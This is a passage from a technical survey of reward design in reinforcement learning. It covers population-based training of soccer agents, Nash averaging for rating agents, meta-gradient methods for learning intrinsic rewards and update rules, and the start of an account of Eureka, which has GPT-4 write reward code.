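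The agents' fitness had never measured how well they played against opponents like the professional testers. During training, an agent met opponents from its own population on constantly changing maps. It could take the same route every time with little risk, because no opponent had hours to study that map and plan around it. The testers had that time, and the agents' policies stayed fixed while the testers learned. A high win rate against the training population is therefore only limited evidence of how well agents will play against people looking for a weakness.

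### Limits of the method

One of the three limits Jaderberg and colleagues name is that it is hard to keep the population diverse, because each copy replaces one agent's policy with another's. If the agents become too similar, playing within the population becomes much like self-play, and they no longer meet the variety of teammates and opponents the method was meant to provide.

The outer loop is also greedy, as population-based training usually is. The reinforcement-learning updates are noisy because it is hard to work out which earlier actions led to a reward. A flag capture, for example, may depend on a teammate who drew the opponents away half a minute earlier. Evolving the reward changes how much each event counts, but the agent still has to learn which of its actions caused the event.

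## Evolving shaping rewards in simulated soccer

The Capture the Flag agents got their rewards from events in the game. In soccer the main event is a goal, and an untrained agent that has to control a simulated body may play for a long time before it scores one. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) therefore added rewards for movement, which a player can earn at every step, and used population-based training to adjust the weights of these rewards.

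### The game and the search

Two teams of two play in a physics simulator, on a pitch about 24 metres long. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning to hit it with an arm. Players pass through each other, so there are no fouls. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Players act 20 times a second, so each makes up to 900 decisions in a match.

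The population has 32 agents, and the system draws four at random for each training match. Each agent's fitness is its Elo rating, and a team's rating is the average of its players' ratings. Luck decides many matches, so a single result moves a rating by less than 0.1 points.

Once an agent has trained for long enough, the system compares it with another agent chosen at random. If the first agent's chance of winning, based on their ratings, is below 47% (a rating gap of about 21 points), it copies the other's neural networks. It also copies each of the other's settings with a probability of one half. Each setting then has a 10% chance of changing by 20%. Agents do not copy each other in the first two billion steps of training.

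### Four rewards with four discount factors

The settings include the weights of four rewards, which Liu and colleagues call channels:

| Channel | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Goal | A reward when its team scores |
| Concede | A penalty when the opponents score |
| Approach | Its own speed towards the ball, or zero if it is moving away |
| Ball to goal | The ball's speed towards the opponents' goal |

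Each channel $j$ has its own weight $\alpha_j$ and its own discount factor $\gamma_j$. The agent learns to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_1 G_1 + \alpha_2 G_2 + \alpha_3 G_3 + \alpha_4 G_4\big], \qquad G_j = r_{j,0} + \gamma_j\, r_{j,1} + \gamma_j^2\, r_{j,2} + \dots,$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is the reward from channel $j$ at step $t$, so $G_j$ is that channel's discounted total for the match. The outer loop evolves the four weights and the four discount factors.

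Separate discounts let the agent look far ahead for some rewards and only a moment ahead for others. At 20 steps a second, a reward loses half its value in a third of a second if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and in 35 seconds if $\gamma$ is 0.999. Goals need a $\gamma$ near 0.999, because the pass that led to a goal may have come many seconds earlier. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 is enough for the approach reward, since a player earns it as soon as it starts running.

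A single high discount factor would make learning harder. Over a full match, a player running steadily at the ball would expect a discounted total of almost 600 times its reward per step, compared with 10 times at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent learns by predicting these totals, and a small error in predicting a large total could hide the effect of a goal.

Separate discounts also have a theoretical drawback. As Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) note in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, choosing the action with the highest predicted total at each step is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy. With two discount factors instead of one, the best plan now may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Ten seconds ahead, a goal discounted at 0.999 keeps 82% of its weight, while an approach reward discounted at 0.9 keeps almost none. Once those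 ten seconds have passed, though, the approach reward counts in full again. An agent may therefore keep chasing the ball even though its best plan is always to stop chasing soon.

### The chaser and the passer

An example with invented numbers shows how selection on wins can correct a shaping reward. Suppose an agent can learn to play in one of two ways. A chaser always runs at the ball. In an average match it earns 40 units of approach reward and its team scores 0.2 goals. A passer holds back when its teammate has the ball, so it earns only 15 units, but its team scores 0.5 goals. If a goal is worth 1 and each unit of approach reward is worth $w$, the chaser earns more in total when

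$$40w + 0.2 > 15w + 0.5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > 0.012.$$

At $w = 0.03$, chasing earns 1.4 and passing earns 0.95, so reinforcement learning will favour chasing however long it runs. An agent with $w = 0.01$ learns to pass instead. It wins more matches, so other agents copy it and the low weight spreads.

In this example, an agent that starts at 0.03 needs five cuts of 20% to get below the threshold. The first four leave it at 0.0123, where chasing still earns more, so selection doesn't favour them because they bring no extra wins. Real behaviour presumably changes more gradually, so that each cut brings some extra wins. Below 0.012, selection doesn't favour further cuts. Inheritance also slows the process, because an agent that copies a passer's networks keeps its own approach weight half the time, and if that weight is high it may learn to chase again.

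The search could not simply start with $w = 0$, because beginners need the approach reward to learn to reach the ball at all.

### From ball chasing to long passes

The weights in the experiment changed much as the example suggests, with the approach reward quickly becoming less important relative to the others. Its discount factor fell once the agents had learned to move, while the discount factors for scoring, conceding and the ball's speed towards goal rose.

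The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, so the agents first learned to score and later learned to defend. A small penalty may do little harm at first because the match ends with the first goal, so a team that scores can no longer concede. The penalty could rise again because, as in Capture the Flag, changes of 20% never reduce a weight to exactly zero.

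Early in the same period, the agents ran at the ball faster and faster, and teammates crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly, and teammates spent more of the match at least five metres apart. The number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than ten metres became far more common. By the end, these long passes were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance, although a pass, unlike an interception, needs two players to cooperate.

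To find out what the agents were responding to, Liu and colleagues also replaced one part of an agent's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten alternatives and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. The ball's position mattered most. After about five billion steps, the other players' positions began to matter more, and the teammate's position had a larger effect than either opponent's.

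In a separate test, they put one player in possession of the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to the left or right. They compared two versions of the same agent, from early and late in training. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* gives these totals for the first five seconds of 100 episodes:

| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
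| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

The early version tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate stood, so its 31 passes to the right were probably loose balls that the teammate happened to reach. The later version passed towards its teammate whichever side the teammate was on. No reward channel is specifically for passing, so the agent must have learned to pass because passing leads to goals. But the test covers only one agent, and other members of the population may have passed less.

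### How much evolution contributed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time and played the resulting agents against three fixed teams:

- *Evolution.* Without any shaping rewards, agents improved quickly once copying began at two billion steps.
- *Shaping.* With the two speed rewards, agents began to beat a team that moved at random almost from the start.
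- *Memory.* Giving memory to the network that predicts future reward seems to have cut the training needed to draw level with the fixed teams from 35 billion steps to 22 billion.
- *Separate channels.* With a separate prediction and discount factor for each reward, agents reached an average lead of 0.2 goals after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but their final results were worse.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of evolving the reward weights, because the outer loop also tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. To isolate it, Liu and colleagues would have had to train a population with fixed shaping weights while still evolving the other settings and copying networks. In three repeated runs of a simpler agent, they single out the exploration setting and the learning rate of the network that predicts reward as changing consistently.

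Whether separate channels helped also depended on the opponents. In a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, the agent with separate channels and full memory had the highest Elo rating. Against the three fixed teams, however, a similar agent without separate channels did better in the end.

### When rankings go in circles

The three fixed teams came from a group of ten that Liu and colleagues had trained by various methods. In a million matches among the ten, team A won or drew 59.7% against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These results are non-transitive because A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but A does not tend to beat C.

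An Elo rating can't represent this, because it gives each team a single number. B had the highest rating, 1084, followed by C with 1069, while A came fifth with 1016. By the usual formula, B should beat A about 60% of the time (Liu and colleagues give 62%), but A won more of their matches than B did.

A win rate has the same weakness, because it depends on how common each opponent is. If the percentages above were simple win rates and the three teams were equally common, B would win 56% of its matches and the other two 47% each, so an outer loop would copy B. But once B made up three-quarters of the population and A and C an eighth each, A would have the highest win rate, at 55%, and the loop would start copying A. After that C would do best, and then B again. The loop would keep selecting winners without producing a team that plays better against all opponents.

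*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out a related danger for population-based training. An agent's Elo rating goes up if the population gains many copies of an opponent it beats, and population-based training makes copies all the time. An agent can therefore rise in the ranking without improving.

### Nash averaging

Their remedy is Nash averaging, which rates each agent against a particular mixture of opponents. If agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, the method first computes

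$$a_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}},$$

which is zero for an even match and positive if $i$ is the favourite. It then considers a game in which two players each choose an agent, possibly at random, and the player with the stronger agent gains $a_{ij}$ from the other. The best strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, is a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Writing its weights as $p^*_j$, the rating of agent $i$ is

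$$n_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, p^*_j .$$

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the rating measures how well each agent does against that one. If the agents beat each other in a cycle, several share the weight. If we treat the three soccer teams' percentages as win rates, the mixture would be about 46% A, 33% B and 21% C, giving the largest share to team A, which ranks fifth by Elo.

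Under Nash averaging, extra copies of an agent don't change the other agents' ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues work through a game like rock-paper-scissors in which the favourite wins 99% of the time, so each $a_{ij}$ is 4.6 or −4.6. Suppose the population has one rock, one pair of scissors and two papers. A plain average rates scissors at 1.15 and rock at −1.15, only because there are two papers. Nash averaging gives rock and scissors a third of the weight each, splits the last third between the two papers, and rates all four at zero.

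Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the results of Nash averaging are only as good as the set of agents in the data, and that a small change in the match results can make the weights jump. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when the method rates agents on many tasks, the rating may depend on just a few of them, and users can't give important tasks more weight. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older method from voting theory, and a later extension to games with more than two players doesn't guarantee that adding copies of an agent has no effect.

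The 2019 experiment used Nash averaging only to choose and weight the three fixed teams for the final tests. The outer loop still selected agents by Elo rating, so both problems could affect it.

### Humanoid players

For their next soccer study, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the players humanoid bodies with 56 joint movements to control, and training had three stages:

1. *Movement.* A neural network learned to imitate an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human football movements. From then on, agents chose a short-term movement goal, and this network turned it into joint movements.
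2. *Drills.* Separate populations learned to follow a moving target, dribble, shoot, and kick to a target. The best agent from each drill then served as the model for a simplified policy that could guide players in a full match.
3. *Matches.* A population of 16 agents learned to play two against two, with a penalty for moving very differently from all four drill policies.

The match stage used the same four reward channels as before, except that only the player closest to the ball on each team received the approach reward. This removed part of the incentive to crowd around the ball, because a second player could no longer earn reward by joining the chase. The designers had to make this change themselves, because evolution could only adjust the weights and discounts of the rewards it was given.

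This time the fitness came from Nash averaging. The system kept a table of results between every pair of agents, with old results gradually counting for less, and scored each agent by its expected result against the Nash mixture. The best possible score was 0.5, and every agent with a positive weight in the mixture had it. Three agents in a cycle would therefore all score 0.5. The system always replaced the agent with the lowest score, so these three would be safe while any other agent scored less. Each agent also played alongside a copy of itself, so the results measured how well the two cooperated, whereas the Capture the Flag ratings were only an extrapolation of this.

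Training took six weeks. In about the first day, the agents learned to run, get up after a fall and win the ball, and teammates again crowded around it. They then began to divide the work. By the end, when one player was near the ball, its teammate stayed away more than 85% of the time, and 40% of passes travelled over ten metres. In a passing test like the one in the earlier study, the player with the ball kicked it towards its teammate's side 60% of the time, modestly above the 50% or so expected from kicking forwards in a random direction.

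### Extra rewards for teamwork

Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could get better teamwork by rewarding it directly. They added one reward for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. For this and three other versions of the method, they trained three populations each:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drill policies and the basic shaping rewards | Best |
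| The same, with two extra rewards for coordination | Good, but generally worse |
| Basic shaping rewards without drill policies | Poor, with players rolling on the floor or hitting the ball with their hands |
| Drill policies with rewards only for goals scored and conceded | Very poor, with players unable to get up after a fall |

Players with the extra rewards could run, get up and control the ball about as well as the best players, but they moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly.

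The search could have reduced the weights of the extra rewards until they hardly mattered, but that would have taken a long time. Each new reward adds a weight and a discount factor, so the two extra rewards raised the number of evolved reward and drill settings from 13 to 17. If the weights changed in steps of 20%, as in the earlier study, cutting one to a tenth of its value would take 11 reductions. With only 16 agents, the search could test only a few combinations of settings at once.

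Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflicted with each other and that population-based training was less effective at searching the larger set of settings. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a larger population with the same rewards would show whether the search was the problem. The result is still a warning for designers, because both extra rewards describe things that good teams do. A team that keeps passing and spreading out may also be slower to shoot.

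As in the 2019 study, none of the versions had fixed shaping weights, so the experiments show that shaping rewards helped when evolution adjusted their weights, but not that evolved weights were better than well-chosen constants.

### Real robots

DeepMind's later work on real soccer robots kept reward weights fixed during training instead of evolving them. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots in simulation to play one against one. Their reward was a weighted sum with a single discount factor, and they chose the weights through what they call "an extensive hyperparameter search". Each agent played against earlier versions of itself rather than a population of agents. This sometimes made learning unstable, and they write that population-based training might have helped. For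 a later version that plays from camera images, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit their results to learning from teacher policies and reusing data from earlier experiments.

Real robots also need rewards that have little to do with winning. Early versions of Haarnoja and colleagues' agent kicked and ran so hard that the robots' knee gears broke, and leaned forward so far that the robots often fell. The researchers added a penalty for high forces in the knees and a reward for staying upright. If an outer loop had selected agents only for winning in the simulator, where a hard kick doesn't break the knee, it would probably have reduced the weights on both the penalty and the reward.

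## Learning a reward by gradient instead of selection

Population-based training changes reward weights at random and spreads the changes whose agents win. This random search may have worked poorly with even 17 settings in the humanoid soccer study. The outer loop can use gradients instead if the reward function has adjustable parameters and the agent learns by a differentiable update. It computes a meta-gradient, the derivative of the agent's later performance with respect to those parameters, and uses it to adjust all of them at once.

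### Differentiating through a learning step

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ the parameters of the internal reward. If $J_\eta(\theta)$ is the return the agent expects under that reward, one learning step with learning rate $\alpha$ is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta).$$

The reward's parameters affect fitness $F$ only by changing the updated policy $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore gives

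$$\frac{dF}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \eta}\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta).$$

The first factor is the effect of the policy on fitness, and the second is the effect of the reward on the learning step.

Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the better one with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so it picks each action half the time. The true reward is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. The internal reward is $\eta$ for the better action and 0 for the other, and the learning rate is 1. The slope of $\sigma$ at zero is 0.25, so the update gives $\theta' = 0.25\,\eta$. Fitness is then $\sigma(0.25\,\eta)$, and its derivative at $\eta = 0$ is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. By linear approximation, raising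 $\eta$ from 0 to 1 raises the chance of the better action from 0.5 to about 0.5625, close to the exact figure of 0.5622.

A real agent has to estimate both factors from experience. If it uses one decision for the update and another to measure fitness, the estimate is 0.25 when it picks the better action both times and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.0625, but three out of four estimates contain no information.

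Fitness doesn't have to be differentiable here either. The gradient estimate multiplies the fitness score by the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's actions, so a win or loss is enough. But if the agent never earns true reward, every estimate is zero and the internal reward never changes.

### Rewards for an agent that plans

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues applied the idea to agents that plan. Such an agent has a model $T$ of the world, looks $d$ steps ahead, and usually takes the action with the highest score $Q_d$. The reward's parameters are the only thing that learns from the designer's objective. Their effect on the scores follows the same recursion as the plan:

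$$\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,a) = \nabla_\eta R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q_{d-1}(o', b^*),$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $a$ an action, $R$ the reward and $b^*$ the best action after the next observation $o'$. The agent can therefore compute the derivative while it plans. Sorg and colleagues proved that, with a fixed model and some technical conditions, the parameters converge to a stable point, which is usually a local optimum.

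They tested the method in the worm world with visible worms. Each bird began with a reward for eating and adjusted it during its life. Birds that planned fewer than six steps ahead ate more if they adjusted their reward. Birds that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from adjusting it, because they could already reach any worm. With a separate reward for each combination of observation and action, birds approached the best possible eating rate at every planning depth. With a smaller set of features, based on how recently the bird had visited a place, birds that planned three to five steps ahead approached that rate sooner, but birds that planned fewer steps never did.

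Sorg and colleagues also gave the birds an incorrect model that left out the walls between corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but birds with the full table of rewards still reached the best rate. A table that large can produce any behaviour, whatever the model predicts. At a planning depth of zero, the table is the policy, because the agent picks the action with the highest entry. A very flexible reward can therefore become another way to store a policy, in which case there is little reason to expect it to help a different agent.

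### Rewards for an agent that learns

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the method to agents that learn their policies. One neural network holds the policy and another computes the internal reward. The policy learns from a weighted sum of the task's reward and the internal reward. The reward network learns from the task's reward alone, which serves as the fitness. Both networks change at every iteration, so the search happens within a single training run.

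The first factor of the meta-gradient strictly requires new episodes from the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episodes and reweight each action by how likely the new policy is to take it. Both factors then depend on the same random actions, which biases the estimate. In the two-action example, estimating both factors from a single decision would give 0.125 on average, twice the true value. Using 80 independent decisions, the number their Atari agents collect per update, would reduce the excess to about 1%.

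In all 15 Atari games tested, agents with a learned reward scored higher than the same agents without one, and in nine games they scored more than 10% higher. They also beat agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive, except in Space Invaders and Asterix. The comparison favours the learned rewards, though. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two extra settings and reported the best, so some of the gain must come from picking the luckiest result. The plain agents kept their default settings.

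Their tests on five simulated bodies are more convincing, since they used the same settings for all five and ten runs for each. To make the tasks harder, they withheld the task reward and delivered it only every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward helped on four bodies and hurt on the ant. In a further test, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards on three bodies, worse on the hopper and better on the cheetah. A constant bonus couldn't have produced these results, because it gives an agent no reason to move forward.

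### Rewards that carry over to new agents

A reward learned alongside one policy may suit only that policy. Zheng, Oh and colleagues therefore trained one reward network across many lifetimes in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a new task, and only the reward network carries over. Fitness is the task reward over the whole lifetime, as in the original optimal-reward framework. The policy learns only from the network's internal reward, which can depend on the agent's entire lifetime so far.

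They used four small grid worlds:

| World | Episodes per lifetime | What varies | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | The place of an invisible goal | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | 50 | The values of objects A, B and C | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then keeping to the better one |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | The values of three locked boxes | Fetching the key before going to a box |
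| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the current favourite just before a swap |

In Random ABC, B is never worth more than zero, so the reward network can learn to discourage it from the start. Whether A or C is better varies between lifetimes, so each agent has to find out. In Key-Box, agents that learned from the task reward alone never learned to open a box, because picking up the key earns nothing.

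A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five. They also trained a second network to predict how much task reward the agent would earn in the rest of its life. This prediction means an action can get credit for information that leads to more task reward many episodes later, but the meta-gradient still tracks the learned reward's effect on the policy through only five updates.

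Replacing lifetime fitness with the score of a single episode made results worse in every world except Empty Rooms. Testing object A may lower the agent's reward in one episode but raise it over the next 48, so a single-episode score penalizes the test. Removing the agent's history from the reward network's input also made results much worse, since the network no longer had a record of which objects the agent had tried.

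They tested transfer in Random ABC by changing the agent:

- *Swapped controls.* Left and right changed places, and so did up and down.
- *Extra actions.* The agent could also move diagonally.
- *A different learner.* The agent used Q-learning, although the reward had developed with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a prediction of future reward together.

The learned reward was useful in all three cases. It depends on where the agent goes, not on which action took it there, so a new agent can learn its own way to the same places. Two methods that transfer policies, MAML and RL², did poorly with the swapped controls, and Zheng and colleagues could not apply them to the other two cases. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents already knew how to move around the room instead of starting from a random policy. All three tests kept the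 same small room and the same kinds of object, so they provide little evidence of how well the reward would transfer to a different task.

### Searches that change the learning algorithm

Two well-known systems resemble reward search, but in the notation $A_M(r)$, they search over the inner loop's learning algorithm $A$ rather than the reward $r$.

Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, evolved a loss function, the quantity that an agent's network learns to minimise. The loss is itself a neural network, which takes in the agent's recent states and actions and the outputs of its policy. In each of 5,000 rounds, the system makes 64 random variations of the loss parameters $\phi$ and trains four agents from scratch on each. It then estimates which way to move $\phi$ from

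$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ here is the size of the variation, and $F$ is the score of the trained agents. This technique, called evolution strategies, yields a gradient without differentiating through the training. The price is 1.28 million training runs.

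Agents trained with the evolved loss learned faster than agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on families of simulated bodies with varying mass, friction or goals. On four of the families, they learned faster without receiving any reward. PPO was at some disadvantage because it works poorly with the small batches of data used in these tests. The loss also taught a simulated ant to reach goals on its left, although evolution had used only goals on its right.

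Any learning algorithm can train on a given reward function. The evolved loss determines how the policy's parameters should change, so it replaces both the reward and part of the algorithm. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore classifies it as loss learning.

DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, keeps the environment's reward unchanged and learns how agents should use it. A meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and computes targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then adjusts its outputs towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so their use can be learned. Many agents in different environments share one meta-network, and a meta-gradient through their updates improves it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020)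 had earlier used toy environments to learn an update rule that worked to some extent on Atari games.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 environments. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, including environments it had not trained on. Results improved as they added more varied environments. Some of the discovered predictions are about upcoming large rewards or how random the agent's future choices will be.

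An independent test by Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, gave a more mixed result. With small networks and four million training steps, agents using Disco103 outscored those using DQN, a much older human-designed algorithm, on two of six games. DiscoRL's own Atari tests used large networks that learned from images for up to 200 million steps, so Gaspard's test mainly shows that the rule's advantage doesn't necessarily carry over to small agents.

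### What gradients cost

A gradient gives a direction in which to change every parameter at once. The reward networks for the simulated bodies have more than 4,000 weights, and tuning that many with random 20% changes would be very slow. The 2018 method also needs only one agent at a time, whereas the soccer populations had 16 or 32.

Learning a general rule takes far more compute. According to Gaspard, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores for 60 hours. Gaspard's search used the same procedure on 16 randomly generated games and took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games but lost to DQN on most of them.

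Memory is often the tighter limit. Differentiating through $T$ updates in the usual way requires storing the network's parameters, the optimiser's internal values and the intermediate results from every update. For a policy with a million parameters and an optimiser that stores two more numbers for each, this takes 12 megabytes per update at four bytes per number, before counting intermediate results. Five updates need 60 megabytes, and 100,000 need 1.2 terabytes. Population-based training stores only the current state of each agent.

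*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganises the calculation to get the same derivative with up to 95% less working memory and up to 25% less time. This technique, which DiscoRL uses, allows longer calculations, but the memory and time needed still grow with each update. Another option, forward-mode differentiation, avoids storing the intermediate results but needs more computation as the number of reward parameters rises, so it could suit a table of 13 weights but not a large network.

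Selection can handle more kinds of fitness and reward than a meta-gradient can. Computing a meta-gradient requires, at every outer step, scores for episodes in which the probability of each action is known. Selection can use a ranking of finished agents, such as one from human votes. It can also compare reward programs with different structures, while a gradient can only tune the constants inside a given program. Both methods require averaging when scores are noisy. In their 2019 study, Zheng and colleagues averaged each meta-gradient over 64 parallel lifetimes.

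Few experiments compare the approaches directly. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe "a severe lack of comparison" between ways of meta-learning reinforcement learning algorithms before their own study, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

### The bias towards quick gains

A meta-gradient that covers only a few updates favours whatever helps within those updates. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and Liao, 2018) called this short-horizon bias and measured it for learning rates. Even meta-gradients computed over 100 steps produced learning rates that were several orders of magnitude too small.

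A small learning rate immediately reduces the random jitter in the parameters, but it also slows progress, and that effect shows up later. Along a direction with a low curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 covers about 10% of the remaining distance in 100 steps, while a rate of 0.001 takes 10,000 steps. The small rate therefore does better in a 100-step test whenever less jitter is worth more than that 10%.

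A reward can have the same fault. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, a gradient computed over a short period of training would presumably raise the reward for worms, because fishing takes a long time to learn.

Differentiating through more of training doesn't always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports tests of differentiating through entire short training runs. This improved the final results substantially on small, simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Evolved Policy Gradients scores agents at the end of training, but even its loss failed when training ran longer than it had during evolution. With a loss evolved over 128 updates, a simulated hopper's performance declined and then collapsed as training continued towards 1,536. The problem went away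 when each agent started from a randomly chosen policy that had trained in an earlier round of evolution.

The greediness of population-based training is a similar bias. The remedy in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* is to select some agents for how fast they can improve. In the simplest case, with two groups, it works like this:

1. The first group uses ordinary population-based training and selects on current score.
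2. An extra worker, the evaluator, copies the network of an agent in the second group and the settings of the best agent in the first, and continues training.
3. The second group's agent gets a higher fitness the faster its evaluator improves, compared with other evaluators at a similar score.
4. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster than the first group's best agent did, that agent copies the evaluator's network.

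The second group can therefore keep a high learning rate that hurts its current score, as long as its networks improve quickly once the rate drops. The method assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, new networks reached 71.7% accuracy with learning-rate schedules from ordinary population-based training, 76.5% with schedules from the new method, and 76.6% with a hand-made schedule. The new method also learned faster and scored higher than ordinary population-based training on a simulated ant and humanoid. In principle, the second group could train on a shaping reward for beginners, which would be selected for how well it prepares them to learn from a later reward. But Dalibard and Jaderberg tuned only the learning rate and, for the simulated bodies, a limit on how far each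 update can move the policy.

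## Language models that write and revise reward code: Eureka

Meta-gradients can't change the structure of a reward program, and genetic programming's random edits often break it. A language model has learned from a lot of human-written code, so its edits usually run and often make sense. *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits Lehman and colleagues with pioneering the use of language models to edit code inside an evolutionary search.

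Eureka applies the idea to reward functions. Ma and colleagues released it in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Much stronger models now exist, so its results date from the start of this line of work and don't reflect its present state. Later systems still use Eureka as a baseline, and *R^2E* draws its test tasks from the same two collections as Eureka.

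### Filling in a template with a language model

Four months before Eureka, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 choose the settings of a fixed template. A user types an instruction, for example that a four-legged robot should stand up on its back feet. GPT-4 first expands this into a description of the motion by filling in the blanks of a form. A second prompt then has GPT-4 turn the description into code that sets the weights $w_i$ and targets $\psi_i$ in

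$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target, such as a body height of $\psi_i$, and $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty that is smallest when the robot reaches the target.

A planner uses this reward to work out the best short sequence of actions at every step, without any training, so the user sees the result at once and can correct it in words. Yu and colleagues used four instructions to make the robot moonwalk. Their system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks with two simulated robots, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills. The description step helped, because without it GPT-4 often wrote a reward for an open drawer but left out one for moving the hand to the handle.

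The template made the rewards reliable but limited them. People had to write a new template for each type of robot, and GPT-4 could only combine the terms they had supplied. Yu and colleagues named designing rewards from scratch as an important next step.

### What Eureka starts from

Eureka has no template. It needs three inputs for each task:

- *A description in words*, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible.
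- *Environment code*, which shows GPT-4 the variables a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
- *A fitness function*, which scores any trained agent.

A script extracts only the part of the environment code that defines the agent's observations. This keeps the prompt short and leaves out the simulator's internals and any existing reward. The instructions are the same for every task. GPT-4 must use only variables from the environment, and its program must return the value of each reward component as well as the total. The prompt also recommends exponentials, which can keep a component within a fixed range.

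The fitness function differs from task to task. It is forward speed for a running robot, the negative of the distance to a target for a quadcopter, and the number of target orientations reached in a row for a hand that turns an object. For two-handed tasks, it is nearly always 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### The search

One round has five steps:

1. *Write.* GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently from the same prompt.
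2. *Train.* A new agent trains on each program that runs. The learning algorithm is PPO, with the settings that came with the task.
3. *Score.* The fitness function scores each trained agent.
4. *Summarise.* Eureka takes the program with the best score and compiles a text summary of its training, called the reward reflection.
5. *Revise.* GPT-4 receives this program and its summary, and writes the next 16.

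For each task, Eureka runs five separate searches of five rounds each. The best program from any round of any search becomes the final reward function.

In each round, GPT-4 revises only the best program from the previous round, even if an earlier one scored higher. A bad round can therefore make later programs worse, although Eureka keeps the higher-scoring earlier program as its result. Hazra and colleagues criticise the search as greedy because it discards all the weaker programs in each round and may settle too early on one design. The five restarts partly make up for this, since each begins with new programs.

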